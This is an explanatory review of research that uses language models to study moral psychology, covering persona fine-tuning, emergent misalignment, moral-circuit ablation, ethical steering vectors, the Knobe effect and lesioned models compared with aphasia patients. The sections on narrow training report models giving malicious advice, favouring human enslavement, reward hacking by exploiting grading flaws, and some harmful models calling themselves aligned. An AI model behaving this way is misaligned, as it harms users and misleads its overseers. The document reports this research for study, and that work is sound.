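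A language model can make the same guess with better information. Its training text probably includes the questionnaires, papers on the Dark Triad that report which traits go with lying and low empathy, and many novels about manipulators. Fine-tuning may therefore have selected a character, and the model's existing knowledge of that character could have produced the rest of its behavior. Lulla and colleagues themselves think the training activated personas the models had already learned from human text.

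They also included a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to stop the models from repeating the training answers. In it, they told the model that it was trained to simulate personality profiles and should reflect the traits in its training. This instruction also makes the result harder to distinguish from acting. A useful control would be to give an unedited model the same system prompt and tell it in a sentence or two which personality to simulate. If it produced the same profile, the fine-tuning would have added very little.

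### Personalities that models play on request

A 2026 study in *Ethics & Behavior*, led by Nuermaimaiti Wubuli, shows what models do when researchers simply ask them to adopt a personality. Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality* describes the study. The team compared responses from 404 people in China with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, and analysed both with the CNI model. They measured four dark traits (the Dark Triad plus sadism) and three "light" ones: humanism, faith in humanity, and Kantianism, which here means treating people as ends in themselves.

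In the human sample, people with darker traits were less sensitive to moral norms, and Machiavellianism and sadism accounted for much of this. People with more faith in humanity were more willing to act. The prompted models got the direction right, with dark characters less sensitive to norms and light characters more so. But the dark characters' sensitivity was close to zero, lower than any real group's, and the four dark traits produced essentially the same pattern of answers, even though Wubuli's team had given the models background on how the traits differ. The team concludes that models have "only a preliminary simulation capacity".

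Two models, asked to play a type of person, produced a caricature of a bad person. Better models or fuller descriptions might do better. The psychologist who wrote the account, and who helped create the scale for the light traits, takes the failure as evidence that machines average away something about human individuality, but the data don't support a conclusion that broad.

Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *When AI "possesses" personality*. They compared 4,832 observations from GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.0 with data from 370 people, and found that the models could simulate different levels of good and evil personality, with significant effects on their moral judgments. Good traits contributed more than evil ones to the agreement between models and people. These findings are more compatible with the Wubuli results than they first appear, because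 a caricature would also change with the level of a trait. A study of callousness depends on models distinguishing dark traits correctly, and the newer Wubuli study found that they did not.

Language models can caricature ordinary personalities as well as dark ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, had GPT-4 play real people with a range of personality profiles, and its answers were more internally consistent than the people's own. A generally kind person will still admit to some unkind habits, but a model told to be kind is less likely to report any.

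### Training in place of acting

Milano and Marocco chose fine-tuning over prompts because, they argue, prompted role-play is performative and brings out surface stereotypes without changing the model's underlying tendencies. When they told an unedited model to act paranoid, it mixed suspicious remarks with reminders that it was an AI and advice to seek professional help. After training it to choose the paranoid response to everyday events, they asked it whether people meant it harm, without telling it to play a part. It answered with a detailed story about a silent boss and friends spreading rumours, and added no disclaimer.

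Their best evidence comes from a control that the Dark Triad study lacked. Besides the depressed and paranoid models, they trained one model to choose gloomy or hostile responses not based on any diagnosis, and another to choose at random. The table gives the average probability that each version assigned to unhealthy answers on a depression questionnaire and a paranoia questionnaire.

| Training | Depression | Paranoia |
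|---|---|---|
| Healthy choices | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressed choices | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid choices | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Generally negative choices | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Random choices | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Training on general negativity raised both scores, while training on either diagnosis mainly raised the score for that diagnosis. Fine-tuning can therefore produce distinct patterns, at least when the training examples are distinct. Studies of moral traits would benefit from the same control. If training on unpleasant answers unrelated to exploiting or hurting people raised harm endorsement as much as training on the Machiavellian questionnaire did, we would learn little about Machiavellianism from the original result.

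The edits still affected the models' factual predictions, which a condition like depression should not change. Milano and Marocco compared how much training changed the likely next word after openings about the self, such as "I feel", and after factual ones, such as a statement about a country's capital. In the depressed version of Llama, the change on factual openings was more than half as large as the change on personal ones (0.50 against 0.88, on a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ). In the paranoid version, it was about a quarter as large.

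The fine-tuned models no longer stepped out of character, but they may still have been playing a role. A language model wrote the training examples from lists of diagnostic criteria, and Milano and Marocco acknowledge that the examples may present a simplified or stereotyped picture of mental illness. No clinician checked the examples, and the researchers did not compare the results with patients. The separation between depression and paranoia could therefore reflect different stereotypes of the two conditions in the model that wrote the examples.

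### When narrow training spreads

Retraining a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct can also cause bad conduct in unrelated areas, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security holes. The models then produced malicious advice and statements in favour of enslaving humans in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

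Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced emergent misalignment in four open models by training them on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. They asked the models eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had another model judge the replies. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the replies were coherent and clearly misaligned, compared with at most 0.42 per cent after training on good answers in the same fields.

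The forbidden experiment requires changing one trait alone, but retraining may change others too. A researcher might train a model on examples that show only indifference to strangers and end up with one that also praises dictators. It would be wrong to conclude from this that indifference leads people to praise dictators.

Adults are not known to change in a closely similar way. A programmer who picks up careless habits at work does not usually come to favour enslaving humanity. Different kinds of bad conduct do tend to occur in the same people, as Dickinson's study illustrates, but they have more than one source. Petrova (2026), in *Dark personalities and flawed logic drive antisocial behavior on separate tracks*, reports that dark traits and cognitive biases both predict rule-breaking without influencing each other. If antisocial behaviour has several separate causes, a single shift that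 worsens everything at once is a poor model of most of them.

### A stereotype of a villain

The leading explanation of the spread is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and training on a narrow set of bad examples makes the villainous ones more active. Vetter and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's hidden states into many directions called features. Training on harmful answers strengthened features related to sarcasm, manipulation and "uncensored" characters, and weakened those related to refusal and empathetic language.

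Steering the models along single features had strong effects. In Google's Gemma 3, one feature produced misaligned replies 62 per cent of the time without any harmful training. Features chosen at random from those that had shifted produced almost none. The team then searched a million web pages for text that activated the effective features, and found stories about villains, descriptions of domination and control, pages about fictional characters, and mocking opinion pieces. A model that draws on this material when it turns bad provides evidence about how people write about bad characters, and could match real antisocial people only where that writing is accurate.

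This explanation is incomplete. When the team fine-tuned models on the human-written pages themselves, coherent misalignment hardly appeared. The highest rate was 4.6 per cent, in a model that also produced incoherent replies nearly a third of the time. Short question-and-answer pairs that another model wrote from the same pages raised the rate to 10.4 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for pairs based on random pages. The effect therefore depends on both the villainous content and its form. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role instead of teaching the model a new one. Text that resembles an assistant's replies would do this better than a story would.

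Two attempts to change what models associate with bad conduct had different results. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic on reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the grading. It reports that misalignment no longer spread once additional training documents had broken the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour. This strongly supports the idea of a learned association, because the act stayed the same and only its meaning changed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) changed how the original training text portrayed AI. This affected how the four models behaved before any narrow training, but all four became misaligned after training on each of three harmful datasets, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. Perhaps the spread of misalignment depends on what a model has learned about the particular act,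 which the general portrayal of AI doesn't affect.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues reject at least the simplest form of the villain explanation. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the harmful training data in the original model's hidden states. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the retrained model's reply, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models prompted to be evil showed no such trend. Rewriting harmful advice as code, or harmful code as advice, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average.

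The two accounts can be reconciled. Training may strengthen villainous features mainly in situations that resemble the training examples. Li and colleagues rule out only a complete change of character that appears equally in every situation. In a moral experiment, a model that learned callousness from advice-style conversations could show more of it when a dilemma is phrased as a request for advice than when the same dilemma is phrased as a report to be completed. An experimenter who used only one format could mistake a dilemma's similarity to the training data for its moral importance.

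Retrained models do not always have a coherent character, either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained one model on six narrow kinds of harmful data. Some of the versions that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, while others identified themselves as aligned AI systems. A personality questionnaire could miss the second group. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that the training also damages a model's general ability to keep characters distinct, and finds that the model's answers in the same role become less stable. A person who lost concern for others could presumably still tell other people's personalities apart.

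A fair test of the stereotype explanation needs a human finding that the model has not read and that contradicts the usual portrayal of villains. Petrova's report suggests using the finding that dark traits and cognitive biases seem to be largely separate in people. Researchers could take an older model, trained before this finding was published, fine-tune it toward dark traits using examples that contain no faulty reasoning, and measure its cognitive biases before and after. If the model became worse at reasoning as well as more callous, and the control trained on generally negative answers did not, the most likely reason would be that the villains it had read about also reasoned badly.

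## Removing the parts of a model that carry moral judgment

Retraining changed the Dark Triad models in many ways at once. Ablation could be more precise, but it can remove moral judgment cleanly only if some part of the model produces moral judgments and does little else. Suppose an edited model no longer prefers comforting a crying child to mocking one. If it also no longer prefers a sound ladder to a rotten one, it has lost far more than concern for others.

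### Three explanations of a "moral" component

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) reports what is probably the most careful test of whether such parts exist. It begins with a problem in the usual method, in which researchers give a model a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and look for components that push the next word toward "justified" or "wrong". That prompt is about a moral matter, calls for a judgment of somebody's conduct, and contains the word "morally", so a component that changes the answer could be responding to any of the three. Neutral prompts are a poor control because they usually differ in all three respects.

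Liga and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in only a few words. One version of each pair is better than the other, but by different standards:

| Standard | Better / worse version |
|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Manners | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
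| Taste | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |

They also wrote descriptive pairs, which concern how good a thing is, not whether anyone acted well, such as a harvest after steady rain and one after drought.

Five people rated 242 pairs without knowing which category each belonged to. The researchers kept the 227 pairs on which at least four of the five agreed with the intended reading: 80 moral pairs, 107 pairs about the other four norms and 40 descriptive pairs. The moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about other norms 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 3 for how much the difference was a moral matter. The team then tested 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Seven were base models, and the other seven were versions of those models trained to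 follow instructions. The researchers wrote down their main hypotheses before running any model on the new pairs.

### One pair, step by step

The main analysis concerns attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words in a text to the current one. The example of the crying child, with invented numbers, shows how the analysis works.

The program shows the model two example sentences, one calling a sunny day good and the other calling a flat tyre bad, followed by "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally". The score is the total probability of 14 approving next words, such as "right", minus that of 14 disapproving ones, such as "wrong". If comforting the child scores 0.6 and mocking the child scores −0.4, the gap of 1.0 measures how strongly the model favours the better version.

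The program then runs the mocking version again, but replaces the output of one attention head with that head's output from the comforting version. If the score rises from −0.4 to −0.3, the head's effect on this pair is 0.1. The program repeats this for every head, one at a time, and adds up the sizes of the effects. If they total 0.5, this head's share is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 20 per cent.

If every head's effect is half as large for the pair about greeting the host, this head moves the score by 0.05 out of a total of 0.25, so its share is still 20 per cent. A researcher who compared only the raw effects, 0.1 and 0.05, might conclude that the head specialises in morality.

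In the smallest Llama model, a comparison of raw effects on moral and neutral prompts identified 442 of the 512 heads as moral. The average effect was 2.25 times as large on the moral prompts. But when Liga and colleagues compared the moral prompts with prompts about other norms in the same form, the ratio was only 1.03, so most of the apparent moral specialisation had come from the choice of control.

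### A circuit for good and bad

For each model, Liga and colleagues took the ten heads that looked most moral in an earlier search on separate pairs. They divided these heads' share of the effect on moral pairs by their share on pairs about other norms. Before the test, they had set a ratio of 1.5 as the threshold for a strong moral preference. With the word "morally" in the prompt, the ratio across the 14 models was 1.00, with a 97.5 per cent confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.07. Without the word it was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads accounted for a slightly smaller share of the effect on moral pairs than on the others.

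The researchers might have picked the wrong heads, so they also chose ten new ones using half of the moral pairs and tested them on the other half. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads favoured moral pairs by a ratio of 1.04. Heads chosen the same way for the other norms favoured those norms by a ratio of 1.01. Neither choice revealed a group of heads specific to morality.

The heads seem to contribute even to judgments that don't involve a norm. They carried about a fifth more of the effect on pairs about norms than on descriptive pairs, but all the descriptive pairs were about things, such as the taste of strawberries. Liga and colleagues then added pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but no norm is involved, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads carried the same share of the effect on these pairs as on pairs about norms. These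 heads seem to belong to a general evaluation circuit, which the models use to judge almost anything as good or bad.

To test whether the models depend on the circuit, the researchers replaced the ten heads' output with its average. With "morally" in the prompt, this reduced the preference by a median of 23 per cent on moral pairs and 28 per cent on pairs about other norms. They then used 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark. Half were acceptable, such as training a dog to shake hands, and half unacceptable, such as smothering a crying baby. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the two halves by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten heads chosen at random.

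The pairs about tents and party hosts show that removing these heads weakens the model's other judgments at least as much as its moral judgment. If Liga and colleagues had run only the ETHICS test, they could have reported that they had found and damaged the model's moral judgment. The subject of the forbidden experiment would stop caring about other people but would still protect her own interests and distinguish good evidence from bad, whereas a model without these heads is worse at all three.

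None of the models was very large, and all completed sentences instead of answering in conversation, so bigger assistants might be organised differently. The result also depends on the answer format. When the models chose between two versions labelled A and B, removing the heads still reduced the preference on moral pairs by a median of 24 per cent, but this reduction was larger than that from every random set of heads in only six of the 14 models. Many experiments in moral psychology ask for a choice, so researchers who find an edit using sentence completion would have to test it again on choices.

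### What is specific to morality

The models contain information about which standard applies. When the prompt ended "is a matter of", in 81 to 92 per cent of cases each model gave the highest probability to the standard the human raters had chosen. Random guessing among the five standards would be right 20 per cent of the time.

In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, Liga and colleagues found the direction in the hidden states associated with the moral words. Removing it, or swapping it for the direction of another standard, reduced the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight. The preference on other pairs fell less or not at all. This edit is fairly specific, as the second premise requires, but far too weak for the forbidden experiment, because a clear preference for comforting the child remains.

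The researchers used sparse autoencoders to select features of the hidden states that separated moral from neutral prompts. Many of the features that looked most moral turned out to detect the word "morally". When a phrase about a harvest ended in "is morally", they responded 70 to 99 per cent as strongly as they did to moral phrases with the same ending. They barely responded to moral phrases without the word, so ablating them would mainly remove the model's response to that word.

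The closest test to the forbidden experiment used 23 matched pairs of scenarios. In one pair, somebody drives off without fastening their child's seatbelt in the first scenario and without fastening their own in the second. The wording is almost identical, but the first puts someone else at risk and the second puts the driver at risk. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the model preferred the better version more strongly when someone else was at risk, and in none did it prefer it less strongly. The models' answers therefore contain at least a trace of what concern for others would produce.

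The components did not reproduce this difference well. In four Llama models, Liga and colleagues found neurons, which are smaller units than heads, whose removal reduced the preference on moral pairs by 5 to 9 per cent and barely affected other norms. But on the twins, removing these neurons weakened the preference about equally for both versions. It fell more for harm to others in only two models, by one or two percentage points. The neurons seem to respond to danger regardless of who is at risk, so removing them would also weaken the preference when a driver's own seatbelt is unfastened. The two seatbelt cases differ in whether they involve concern for others, and the team identified no component that accounts for much of that difference.

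Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people's moral judgment is a separate capacity or one use of a general capacity to evaluate conduct. Liga and colleagues take no side, since their results are about models. If the second view is right, models and people may be alike in this respect. But removing a person's moral judgment would then also damage other judgments, so no otherwise healthy adult could lack only moral judgment.

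### Steering toward rival theories

Steering might still shift moral judgment in a particular direction. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) tested this with two theories that often disagree. Kantian deontology judges an act by the rule it follows, and act utilitarianism judges it by the welfare it produces.

For each theory, Xu and Sun recorded a model's hidden states under an instruction to apply the theory and under a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons, then built a steering vector from the difference. Another language model scored each reply to new dilemmas from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory. As a control, which they call a competing-target test, Xu and Sun compared each vector with the one built in the same way for the rival theory. Most studies compare a vector only with random vectors or with no steering,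 and neither comparison would show whether the effect of a "Kantian" vector is specifically Kantian.

Asking for one theory, Kantian or utilitarian, in a written instruction raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, for a combined shift of between three-quarters of a point and a full point. However, steering with the Kantian vector produced scores within a few hundredths of a point of those from the utilitarian vector in all three models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. At the strongest dose in the main experiment, the two vectors produced identical replies in between a twentieth and a third of cases, although in one model this was mostly because neither vector had changed the reply.

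The explanation is simple arithmetic. Any two vectors K and U have a shared part s and a specific part d:

K = s + d and U = s − d

With K = (4, 1) and U = (4, −1), the shared part, s, is (4, 0) and the specific part of K is (0, 1). The squared length of K is 16 + 1 = 17, so the specific part accounts for 1/17, about 6 per cent. In the real vectors it was 5 to 8 per cent. Steering with either K or U therefore mostly adds s. Xu and Sun found that s points in a similar direction to a vector built from a request to apply some ethical theory without naming one. An instruction to reason like a Kantian is also an instruction to reason by a theory, and this more general instruction accounts for most of the vector.

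The same method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so steering can work in some cases. Steering more strongly along d alone also recovered between a quarter and four-tenths of the separation that instructions achieved, before the replies lost too much quality. The evidence comes from 32 dilemmas. The two models that scored the replies agreed only weakly on the Kantian score, but both led to the same conclusion, and identical replies can be recognized without scoring.

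A study of callousness could fail in the same way. If researchers built a vector by contrasting "answer as a callous person" with a neutral instruction, the vector would also encode the request to play a character. To test for this, they could build matching vectors for a cowardly person and a lazy one, and check whether the callous vector raises endorsement of harm more than the other two. If all three raised it equally, the result would have little to do with callousness.

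### Moral foundations inside models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence that models represent different moral concerns separately. The researchers started from Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they collected about 200 scenarios and computed a direction in the hidden states of each of 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

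All five directions separated matching posts from comparison posts better than chance in all seven base models, so this structure does not depend on assistant training. The separation was sometimes slight. At the minimum Yu and colleagues report, a direction would rank a matching post above a comparison post a little over 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

Steering worked better, with a much stronger effect than a few per cent. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding more of a direction steadily raised the model's score for that foundation on a questionnaire, and subtracting it lowered the score. However, a rise in the intended score doesn't show that the scores for the other four foundations stayed the same. Steering also shifted the models' answers about political ideology and general values in ways that match known correlations in people,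 such as the link between conservatism and concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity.

Yu and colleagues see the political shift as a sign that the directions capture something real, but for the forbidden experiment the shift is a side effect. Although people who care more about authority tend to be more conservative, that doesn't show that changing an adult's respect for authority would change their politics.

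Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, had less success. They built each steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and applied it at a fixed middle layer. Steering flattened the differences between all five foundations instead of moving one. Written descriptions of a person moved the scores as intended in the models that passed an attention check. Yu and colleagues used far more examples and selected the layer where steering worked best, which probably explains much of the disagreement. One failed attempt at a specific edit is therefore weak evidence about whether a better one exists.

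*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the directions for six moral foundations, the usual five plus liberty, in three base models. It measured the cosine between directions, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. At a typical layer of the smallest model, the cosine averaged 0.26 among the foundations and 0.013 among six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic. The foundations are therefore distinct but have something in common, which might be morality or just emotional charge, though the paper did not test which.

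Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of about 0.26 between the directions for care and fairness, so removing the care direction would leave √(1 − 0.26²), or about 97 per cent, of the length of the fairness direction. This looks promising for ablation, but Reblitz-Richardson did not remove the directions. Liga and colleagues found that a model can clearly represent the distinction between moral and other matters while its verdicts hardly depend on it.

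The side effects of an edit might also differ between models and people. Moral Foundations Theory groups care with fairness and liberty, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this grouping in models. Most regularly, care was grouped with sanctity, at 10 of the 16 layers in the smallest model. His test could not have given a significant result, because six foundations divide into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10. But the predicted grouping never ranked higher than fourth of the ten. If the pairing of care and sanctity is real, weakening care in a model might also weaken its objections to desecration, a side effect that the theory gives no reason to expect in a person.

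Reblitz-Richardson also computed directions for dilemmas that set one foundation against another, such as one in which a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. On average, only about 12 per cent of a dilemma's direction came from the directions of its two foundations, so removing the care direction could leave most of the model's representation of the nurse's dilemma in place. Patients with prefrontal damage differed most clearly from other people on conflicts of this kind.

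So far, the second premise has clear support only for weak edits. Steering along the foundation directions is the most promising candidate for a strong edit that would support it. Researchers would have to show that steering against care changes the care score but leaves the scores for the other foundations, and judgments about tents and party hosts, roughly unchanged.

### The Knobe effect in models

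A narrower target, such as the Knobe effect, a well-known quirk in how people judge intentions, might be easier to remove. In the original scenario, a company chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. He says he cares only about profit and goes ahead. In another version, the programme will help the environment, and he responds the same way. Young, Cushman and colleagues (2006), in *Does emotion mediate the relationship between an action's moral status*, gave both versions to 936 people online. Eighty per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 9 per cent said he helped it intentionally.

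Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for this effect in Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They used 80 short scenarios, half with bad side effects and half with good ones, and asked the models to rate how intentional each side effect was from 0 to 10. In the base models, the average rating for bad side effects was 0.06 to 0.51 points higher than for good ones. After the developers' fine-tuning, the gap was 1.60 in Llama, 1.67 in Mistral and 3.83 in Gemma. In a larger Gemma model, the gap grew from 0.39 to 6.07.

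Raimondi and colleagues then replaced the activations at a single layer of each fine-tuned model with those of its base version. At the best layer, the gap fell to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma. They conclude that the bias is located in a small set of middle-to-late layers and that a targeted edit can remove it.

Their algorithm replaces much more than "a single layer". It runs the base model up to the chosen layer and passes the whole hidden state at that point to the remaining layers of the fine-tuned model. The hidden state contains everything that earlier layers have contributed, so the fine-tuned model's own earlier layers no longer influence the answer. When the researchers patched Llama at layer 11 of 32, they in effect joined roughly the first third of the base model to the last two-thirds of the fine-tuned one.

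Patching was almost certain to shrink the gap at some layer. Patching at the last layer would leave practically nothing of the fine-tuned model except the final step that turns the hidden state into probabilities, so the gap would be close to the base model's, which was very small. The reported figures are also the lowest across all the layers. The result shows that the effect depends on something fine-tuning changed at or before the chosen layer, but not that the effect is located in that layer.

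To check for side effects, Raimondi and colleagues ran four general benchmarks and reported only minor losses of around 1 per cent. Their own scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, suggest a different reading:

| MMLU score, % | Base | Fine-tuned | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 63.4 | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| Mistral | 59.5 | 53.4 | 59.3 |
| Gemma | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.7 |

In all three models, the patch moved the score more than three-quarters of the way back to the base model's. This improved Mistral's score, which is why the average loss looks so small. On a test of truthfulness, Mistral fell from 55.9 to 46.1 per cent, most of the way back to the base model's 42.6. The patch seems to undo much of what fine-tuning changed, including the Knobe effect.

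None of the four benchmarks tests whether the patched models still condemn cruelty or dishonesty. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) includes a check that would help. It contains more than 1,200 edits to single judgments, such as making a model associate cheating on an exam with creativity instead of dishonesty. Each edit comes with neighbouring prompts about other matters, whose answers should stay the same. Ripa and Davies ran their main experiments on GPT2-XL, a very old model, because they had limited computing resources, but the benchmark is meant for language models in general.

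### The Knobe effect in patients

The Knobe effect allows an unusually direct comparison between models and people. In *Lesion to the vmPFC abolishes intentionality (mis)attribution in the Knobe effect*, Starita, Degni and colleagues (2025) tested 23 healthy people and 11 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The six patients who approved more sacrifices had damage to the same region. The study used 20 of the 80 scenarios that Raimondi and colleagues gave to the models, with the same rating scale. The two studies share an author. The table gives average ratings of how intentional the side effects were.

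| Respondents | Bad side effects | Good side effects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 8.69 | 6.18 | 2.51 |
| Patients | 6.98 | 6.25 | 0.73 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Llama, base | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Mistral, base | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma, base | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |

The patients' gap was significantly smaller than the healthy group's and not significantly different from zero. "Abolishes" may still be too strong, because a gap of 0.73 remained and 11 patients are too few to rule out a small effect.

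An earlier study found the opposite. Young and colleagues gave the two chairman scenarios to seven patients with damage to the same region or its connections. All seven said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and only two said he helped it intentionally. Five of the seven showed the Knobe effect, nearly the same proportion as among healthy people. But the patients could answer only yes or no. If their sense of the chairman's intention had dropped from 8.7 to 7 on a ten-point scale, they would presumably still have said yes, so the two studies may disagree less than they appear to.

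An intervention nearly eliminated the gap between ratings of bad and good side effects in both the patched models and the patients, but the underlying ratings may have changed differently. The patients rated bad side effects lower than healthy people did, and good ones practically the same. The base models rated both kinds lower than the fine-tuned models did. Raimondi and colleagues report only the gap after patching, not the two ratings. If patching returned Mistral to its base ratings, its rating for good side effects would have fallen from about 6.4 to 3.6, a drop that did not occur in the patients.

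The causes may also differ between the patients and the models. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality*, the source of the 80 scenarios, argues that emotion leads people to see bad side effects as intentional, while a sense of what is statistically normal leads them to deny that good ones are. The patients fit this account well, because their emotional responses were blunted and only their ratings of bad side effects were low. But *Cold Side-Effect Effect* disputes the account and argues that emotion does not produce the asymmetry. The models lost part of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and nobody has shown that this part functions like an emotion.

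A missing Knobe effect is also weak evidence that a model resembles the patients, since a respondent who ignored the scenarios would show no effect either. Starita and colleagues checked for this by asking the patients whether each scenario was positive or negative, and they could still tell. Researchers could ask a patched model the same question. If it couldn't tell killing babies from saving them, its equal ratings wouldn't be evidence of a resemblance.

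A better comparison would use several effects of the same injury. Besides approving more personal sacrifices, patients with ventromedial damage tend to judge attempted and accidental harms by the outcome rather than the person's intention, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage. Researchers could patch a model at the layer that removes the Knobe effect, then test it on footbridge dilemmas and a failed poisoning. If the model approved more sacrifices, excused the failed poisoner and rated good side effects as before, the resemblance to these patients would be hard to dismiss as a coincidence.

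## What damage to a model can show about the human mind

The third premise is that an edit to a model corresponds to a change that can occur in people. The shared loss of the Knobe effect is weak evidence for this. Language offers a better test, because clinicians have recorded the errors of people with aphasia in great detail, and several teams have damaged language models and scored them on tests like those clinicians use. If the correspondence fails for language, moral psychologists have little reason to expect it for moral judgment, where they have far fewer patients to compare with.

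### Aphasia in models and in people

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* reports the most direct comparison between damaged models and people with aphasia. The researchers damaged five small models, each with about a billion parameters, and gave them 20 short language tasks, such as describing a scene or repeating a sentence. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each reply for 21 symptoms, using an adapted clinical test. It checked 6,000 samples of transcribed human speech in the same way, 1,000 from people with each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia.

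Every symptom turned up somewhere in the 112,426 model outputs, but the proportions were very different from the human ones.

| Symptom | Human samples | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Wandering off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The model figures include light damage and some undamaged runs, so a lower rate could mean that the average model was less severely damaged. Lighter damage can't explain why models got stuck in loops four times as often as people and almost never had trouble finding a word. One damaged model, asked to describe a scene, wrote "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over. The researchers had the models always choose the most probable next word, which encourages repetition and accounts for part of the looping.

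Human symptoms also come in groups, which is why clinicians can speak of types of aphasia. The researchers checked this on 561 texts, 306 from people and 255 from models, that speech specialists had marked by hand. In people, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, and in models only three did. Fifty of the human texts fitted the textbook description of a classic type of aphasia, while none of the model texts did.

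Larger models also needed more damage before they showed symptoms. In a model with 7 billion parameters, zeroing parts of a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. When the researchers damaged several layers at once, symptoms returned, and zeroing a quarter of the weights in one kind of matrix made 41 per cent of the outputs loop. They tested larger models only briefly, but the result makes it harder to compare a layer with a brain region, since a small stroke in certain regions can leave a person unable to speak.

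The researchers conclude that the familiar patterns of aphasia depend on how human brains learn and process language. If the patterns followed from the structure of language itself, damage to any system that handles language should produce them.

### Models fitted to patients

Other teams have reached more hopeful conclusions. In *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, Wang and Li (2025) disrupted parts of a model to reproduce the behaviour of people with aphasia. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) describes a similar attempt on a model built from sub-networks called "experts", only a few of which process any given word.

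*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* claims to reproduce Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and poor grammar but understand fairly well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers trained copies of a model on transcripts of each type, then damaged the 2 per cent of experts that had contributed most to the training. When asked "How are you today?", the model with Broca damage answered with little more than "Yes".

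Targeted damage lowered the model's score on a standard clinical test more than random damage of the same size, so the method had found parts that matter to the score. But a low total score doesn't distinguish Broca's from Wernicke's aphasia. Clinicians diagnose aphasia below 93.8, and the undamaged models scored only 93.97 to 94.82, so a very small loss was enough for a diagnosis. In a comparison model without experts, the two kinds of damage led to similarly low scores.

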